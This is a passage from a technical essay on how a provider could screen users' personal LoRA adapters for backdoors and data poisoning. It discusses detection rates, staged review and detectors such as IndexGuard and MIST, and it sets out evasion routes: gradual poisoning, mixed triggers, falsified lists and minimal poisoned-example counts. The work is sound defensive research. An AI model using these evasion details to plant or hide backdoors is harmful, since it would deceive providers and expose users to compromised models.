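|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 527,000 | 1 in 5,900 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 | 1 in 650 |
| 627 | 0.48% | 4,800 | 1 in 54 |

The true rates may be far below these limits. The table also can't be used to rank the detectors, because they were testing for different things. Even the 53% limit is too optimistic for Lelle's threshold, which was set partly using the same four adapters.

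The provider would need a false-positive rate below 0.009% to be confident that at least half of its flags are real. To show in advance that the screen meets this rate, the provider would have to test it on about 33,000 harmless adapters without a false alarm.

Running the screen on the fleet gives a better estimate of its false-positive rate. Nearly every adapter in this fleet is harmless, so the share flagged is almost the same as the false-positive rate. If the screen flags 5,000 of one million adapters, the rate is about 0.5%. The provider can then adjust the threshold until the screen flags only as many adapters as it can review. But the provider can't tell from the number of flags how many unsafe adapters the screen missed, and this estimate doesn't work for harmful changes that are common, as weakened refusals may be.

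The figures in the table assume that the fleet resembles the test set. Suppose 1% of users write in a language that no test user wrote in, and the screen flags half of their adapters. That adds 5,000 false flags, more than the 4,800 in the last row, and all of them affect one group of users. The 90% catch rate depends on the same assumption. If the fleet contains kinds of backdoors that the calibration set lacked, the screen may catch far fewer.

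### Why a weak screen can still help

When only one flagged adapter in 650 is unsafe, a provider can't delete adapters or accuse users based on a flag alone, but it can use flags to decide which adapters to inspect further. One in 10,000 adapters overall is unsafe, so unsafe adapters are about 15 times as common in the flagged group as in the whole fleet. This ratio equals the share of unsafe adapters that are flagged (90%) divided by the share of all adapters that are flagged (5.8%).

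Suppose the provider can review 10,000 adapters. If it picks them at random, it will find one unsafe adapter on average. If it picks them from the adapters flagged by a poor screen, which catches 60% of unsafe adapters and flags 10% of the fleet, it will find six. With the 5.8% screen, it will find about 15. With the 0.48% screen, it will find all 90 that the screen caught, after fewer than 5,000 reviews. At the 53% limit, the concentration is only 1.7, so the screen would hardly be worth running.

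### Reviewing in stages

A provider can run the fastest test on every adapter and the slower ones only on those that remain. Extracting weight features takes about a second per adapter at Lelle's speed, or about 280 CPU-hours for a million adapters. A 64-core machine could finish in a little over four hours.

The provider then runs an activation probe on the flagged adapters. Suppose the probe processes 50,000 tokens per adapter, as the Activation Difference Lens does, and flags 90% of the unsafe adapters it receives and 5% of the harmless ones. These two rates are illustrative, since no one has measured them for personal adapters. The adapters the probe flags go on to a behavioral test with 330 prompts, the number in Qi and colleagues' set.

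| Stage | Adapters, 0.48% screen | Work | Adapters, 5.8% screen | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight features | 1,000,000 | 280 CPU-hours | 1,000,000 | 280 CPU-hours |
| Activation probe | 4,900 | 240 million tokens | 58,000 | 2.9 billion tokens |
| Behavioral test | 320 | 105,000 answers | 3,000 | 990,000 answers |

Testing the whole fleet behaviorally would take 330 million answers. With the better screen, about one in four adapters that reach the last stage is unsafe, which is high enough for people to examine each case. At this stage the provider can also ask for a description of what the adapter learned, test whether that description is true, and use crosscoders, which need far more computation, only on the few adapters still unexplained.

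Each stage also misses some unsafe adapters. Two stages in sequence that each catch 90% of them catch 81% together, if their errors are independent. The behavioral test, which comes last, may miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't in its prompts. A provider should therefore not treat a normal result as proof that the earlier flags were wrong, especially if both the weights and the internal states looked suspicious.

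The savings also depend on the weight screen and the probe making different mistakes. If an unusual writing style triggers both, the probe will remove fewer false alarms than the table assumes. On image adapters, combining weights with internal states improved classification, so their errors were not identical there. A provider would have to measure how often the errors overlap on its own users' adapters.

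Users don't have to wait while a new adapter is reviewed, because the provider can keep serving the previous version, or the base model alone, until the review is finished. A false alarm therefore does much less harm than it would on a public platform, where a block can remove somebody's work from view.

### What an unflagged adapter may still contain

In the example, the weight screen lowers the chance that an unflagged adapter is unsafe from one in 10,000 to about one in 100,000, but only for the kinds of change represented in the calibration set. An unflagged adapter may still contain an unfamiliar kind of backdoor or a harmful change in matrices that the detector doesn't read. It may also inherit a problem from the base model, which doesn't appear in the weight difference. The provider can't catch everything else by flagging whatever looks unusual, since novelty detection did no better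 than chance on the age of an image adapter's subjects.

Auditing a random sample of unflagged adapters can reveal a widespread problem, such as refusals weakening across the fleet, but is unlikely to reveal a rare one. A sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including any of the ten unsafe adapters that the screen missed. If the sample contains no unsafe adapters, the rate among unflagged adapters is probably below 0.3%, which could still mean up to 3,000 unsafe adapters.

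Planting known cases is more informative. The provider could train 100 poisoned adapters with its usual recipe, mix them into the fleet without telling the reviewers, and count how many the full process catches. If it catches 90, the true catch rate for that kind of attack is probably between 82% and 95%. The planted adapters should never serve real users, and the provider should vary their triggers and harmful effects, since catching one kind doesn't show that the process would catch others.

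### What a provider controls

A public platform has to accept whatever people upload. In the survey behind *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, 47% of the adapters with a known rank had rank 16, and the rest ranged from below 2 to above 64. The surveyed adapters were made for at least seven families of base models. About a fifth of those whose layout was known changed no attention matrices, so a detector that reads only those matrices would have nothing to examine.

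Ordinary uploads can also look like attacks. Among 13,224 adapters with detailed training records, 12.4% used a rare trigger word, which is a normal way to make an image generator produce a particular person or object. Only 22 combined such a word with training that keeps the adapter's behavior ordinary when the word is absent. A platform that searched for triggers would therefore flag many adapters that have them for innocent reasons, though few users of a personal assistant would want a trigger.

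A provider that trains every adapter can use the same base model, rank and training method for all of them, so that differences in these settings don't obscure a harmful change. It can also start every adapter from the same random numbers, which may remove some of the seed effects that hid Lelle's backdoors at 7B.

*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) illustrates why a fixed rank matters. Rane trained a classifier on the sizes and singular values of rank-16 language adapters to recognize the subject area of their training data. When given five rank-64 adapters from five different areas, the classifier labeled all of them medical.

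Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues point out that a platform can reduce most of the potential harm by reviewing its most popular files first, because thousands of people may download a single poisoned adapter. The provider of personal adapters can't prioritize by popularity, since each adapter serves only one user, but it can compare every adapter with the rest of its fleet and with the same user's earlier versions.

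### Looking for groups of similar adapters

*INDEXGUARD* (Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris, 2026) compares adapters with one another and needs no labeled examples. It is designed for federated learning, in which clients such as hospitals train a shared adapter on their own data and a server averages their weight changes. Because every client receives the average, a few attackers can spread a backdoor to all of them. In one test, two of the ten clients were attackers who poisoned 5% of their own data, and the backdoor in the shared adapter eventually worked nearly every time.

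IndexGuard checks the clients before the server averages their changes:

1. Each client subtracts the adapter it received from the one it has trained.
2. It finds the K entries of B and A that changed most and sends their positions to the server, without the values.
3. For every pair of clients, the server calculates the share of positions that both lists contain, |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ|/K.
4. It groups similar clients and excludes any smaller group whose members overlap with each other unusually strongly.

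The reasoning is that honest clients have different data, while attackers who share a trigger all teach the adapter the same extra behavior. Comparing raw entries of B and A is normally meaningless, but it works here because all clients start each round from the same adapter.

With 30 clients, six of them attackers, the AUC was between 0.982 and 1.000 for news classification, film reviews and instruction following. With 100 clients and 20 attackers, it was between 0.984 and 0.994. The differences behind these scores are small. In one experiment with a biblical-style trigger, pairs of attackers shared 28% to 41% of their positions, pairs of honest clients shared 24% to 33%, and mixed pairs shared 20% to 29%. The ranges overlap, so the method depends on the pattern across a whole group.

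This is a problem for a fleet in which unsafe adapters are rare. In Dogani and colleagues' tests, at least 5% of the clients were attackers, whereas only 0.01% of the adapters in the example are unsafe. A random group of 100 adapters has only a 1% chance of containing an unsafe one, and a single unsafe adapter has no other unsafe adapter in the group to resemble. Comparing every pair in the whole fleet would require half a trillion comparisons, which would take one processor about 58 days at ten microseconds each.

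The provider could instead compare only the adapters that its weight screen has flagged. The 4,900 flagged adapters form 12 million pairs, which would take about two minutes to compare at the same speed. The comparison could reveal a coordinated attack, such as one that reached many users through the same poisoned newsletter. It could also group harmless users who share a language or profession, so a reviewer would still have to find out what each group has in common.

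Attackers are harder to find when they use different triggers. When Dogani and colleagues split the attackers between a rare-word trigger and a sentence-structure trigger, even a version of the method adapted to this case reached an AUC of only 0.833. That version always excludes at least one group, so it would raise false alarms in a fleet with no attackers.

A dishonest client can also send a false list. When only 10% of the positions that distinguished an attacker's list came from its poisoned adapter, the AUC fell to 0.55. Users can't do this if the provider trains the adapters and makes the lists itself.

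### Comparing an adapter with its earlier version

A user's previous adapter may be a better reference than other people's adapters, because it shares most of the new adapter's interests and habits. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026) built a detector called MIST around this kind of comparison in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*. They tested it on image classifiers, and it uses internal states instead of weights. The "spectra" in the title are histograms of neuron activity, not singular values.

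MIST first learns what a harmless update looks like. It trains a model on half of a trusted dataset, fine-tunes it on the other half, and measures how much the histogram in one late layer has changed for each class of picture. Fifteen repetitions give the average change μ for each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the changes vary together. For a new update with changes x, MIST calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance

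D² = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

D² measures how far an update deviates from the average, relative to how much harmless updates normally vary. Suppose two classes' changes vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. If both changes are 0.5 above average, D² is 0.25 + 25 = 25.25, and almost all of it comes from the class that normally varies little. MIST flags an update when D² exceeds a limit that, in theory, only one in a thousand harmless updates should exceed.

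Pasini and colleagues tested MIST against eight kinds of backdoor on four image datasets. It was right 95% of the time after a single update and flagged none of the 40 clean models. When they added one more clean update without recalculating the baseline, accuracy fell to 89% and MIST flagged six of the 40, or 15%. In a fleet of a million clean adapters, that rate would produce 150,000 false alarms after every round of retraining.

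To fix this, they suggest recalculating the baseline whenever trusted data becomes available. A provider has far more data for this than fifteen training runs, because it can observe how thousands of users' adapters change between versions. It could apply the same formula to features of the weight difference between two versions. No published study appears to have tried this on language adapters.

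An attacker could spread poison across many updates so that no single update looks unusual. Comparing each new adapter with the user's first version as well as the previous one would make this harder. But harmless changes also accumulate, so the provider would need a separate baseline for each number of updates. If the provider adopts each new version as the trusted reference, a backdoor that gets through once becomes part of the reference for later checks.

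### Comparing an adapter with a trusted pool

A provider can also check whether an adapter is close to a combination of adapters it already trusts. *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (2026) proposes that adapters for similar tasks on one base model lie close to a common low-dimensional subspace. It reports that one set of directions can approximate all the adapters in its test with little loss of performance.

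Polly (2026), in *Learning Only What Valid Adapters Can Express*, uses such a subspace to restrict training. Polly took 196 public adapters for flan-t5-large, a medium-sized language model, and allowed new adapters to take only the form

Δ = m + c₁b₁ + … + c₁₂₈b₁₂₈

where m is a reference point such as the average adapter, the b terms are shared directions, and training chooses only the 128 coefficients. On clean classification data, this did as well as ordinary LoRA. When Polly inverted the labels, ordinary LoRA's accuracy fell to between 3% and 26%, while the restricted method kept 62% to 96% on tasks that the pool covered. The restricted method also couldn't fit corrupted data, leaving a training error about 120 times as high as on clean data. A provider can monitor that number without reading anyone's history.

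The protection against backdoors depended on the target behavior. An attacker who worked within the subspace succeeded 8% of the time when the target was unlike anything in the pool, but 85% when it resembled a common behavior. Unrestricted LoRA also learned better on tasks that the pool covered poorly, so restricting adapters to the subspace would give people with unusual needs worse personalization.

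Polly tested a restriction on training. A provider could turn it into a screen by measuring how much of a finished adapter lies outside the subspace, but a large remainder wouldn't necessarily be suspicious. Polly found that 30% to 38% of an adapter's weight norm had no useful function on the tested tasks. The shared directions that Sui and colleagues learned from one group of users also didn't account for a large part of other users' adapters. A screen would have to compare each remainder with the normal range for harmless users.

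Finding a trustworthy pool is easy if harmful changes are rare. A random sample of 1,000 adapters from the example fleet has a 90% chance of containing none of the 100 unsafe ones. But if ordinary training weakens refusals in most adapters, the pool will contain mostly weakened adapters, and the screen will treat the weakening as normal. The provider therefore needs to measure the pool's safety directly before using it as a reference.

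### After a change of base model

Changing the base model invalidates most of this calibration. Even if the new model's matrices have the same dimensions and the old detector can still run on its adapters, the harmful pattern may appear elsewhere in the weights. Poisoning enlarged the gate matrices most in Lelle's 1.5B model but the up matrices most in the 7B model.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs can also change with the model. Five had no effect on Lelle's smaller model but made the backdoor work 58% of the time on the larger one. If the provider kept making calibration adapters with 25 poisoned examples each, it would train the new detector on much heavier poisoning than an attacker now needs. It should first find out how few poisoned examples are enough on the new model, then include adapters trained with about that many.

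Activation probes need new thresholds as well. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested fixed probes that detect harmful prompts from a model's internal states while LoRA training changed the model. Safety training disrupted the probes more than the same amount of general training did. In one layer, it seemed to move harmless prompts toward the side the probe treats as harmful, though the paper presents this as an interpretation, not a proven cause. Some of the safety data also overlapped with the test prompts. If the effect is real, a threshold set on the base model could produce extra false alarms for adapters that became safer.

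When the provider changes the base model, it has to retrain every personal adapter, and it can't compare the new weight differences with those from earlier versions. In the first screen after the change, it can compare adapters only with each other and with new calibration adapters. Keeping a list of users whose earlier adapters turned out to be poisoned would help, because the same data may still be in their histories and could poison the new adapters.

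A careful provider would therefore prepare the new screen before moving everyone to the new model. It could retrain a few thousand users' adapters first, use some to set the threshold and the rest to count false alarms, and plant poisoned adapters among them to measure how many the screen catches.

### The privacy cost of screening

The features that help a screen can also reveal what a user has been writing about. Rane trained 36 adapters on 18 datasets from five areas: medicine, code, mathematics, languages other than English, and fiction and poetry. Rane then tested whether a classifier could identify the area of datasets excluded from its training, using one of three kinds of evidence. The figures in the second row account for the dependence between adapters trained on the same dataset.

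| | Weight statistics | Internal states | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct area (20% by guessing) | 42% | 61% | 64% |
| 95% confidence interval | 19–64% | 42–81% | 42–86% |

The result for weights could still be chance. Rane's statistics covered only the size and distribution of changes, which suggests that a screen based on such numbers reveals less about a user than running the model does. Features that include directions reveal more. In the image study, an adapter's nearest neighbor by strongest output direction belonged to the same subject category 90% of the time.

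Using only 48 numbers per adapter, Rane's classifier matched every adapter to the right dataset among the 18 it had been trained to recognize, including adapters trained on a new random sample from the same dataset. If personal histories behave similarly, someone with access to stored features could link two versions of a user's adapter even after the provider had removed the user's name. The provider should therefore protect these features as personal data and delete them once it no longer needs them for comparison.

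An attacker with access to the adapter may also be able to tell whether a given text was in the training data. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tested fifteen such attacks and reached an AUC of 0.775 under conservative training settings. According to the paper, access to the original model increases the risk because an attacker can compare the two models' outputs on the text. Anyone who runs a screen for the provider has that access.

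Smaller personal parts reduce the amount of data to protect but don't remove the need to protect it. Sui and colleagues note that their eight-number user codes still need access controls, as do the histories and the shared components. Eight numbers are also easily enough to distinguish a million users.

False alarms further reduce privacy because each one leads to a closer look at an innocent person's adapter. With the 0.48% screen, the provider would probe the adapters of about 4,800 harmless users, and about 240 of those users would reach the final stage, where a description could reveal what they write about. With the 5.8% screen, the numbers would be 58,000 and 2,900. A provider can limit the exposure by letting reviewers see a description only when the earlier evidence is strong.

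If users train adapters on their own devices, the provider could screen them without receiving the weights. Dogani and colleagues suggest that clients hash each position in their lists together with a secret, which all clients share and which changes every round, and send the hashes to the server. The server can still count matching positions but can't tell which weights they refer to. The protection fails if any client gives the server the secret.
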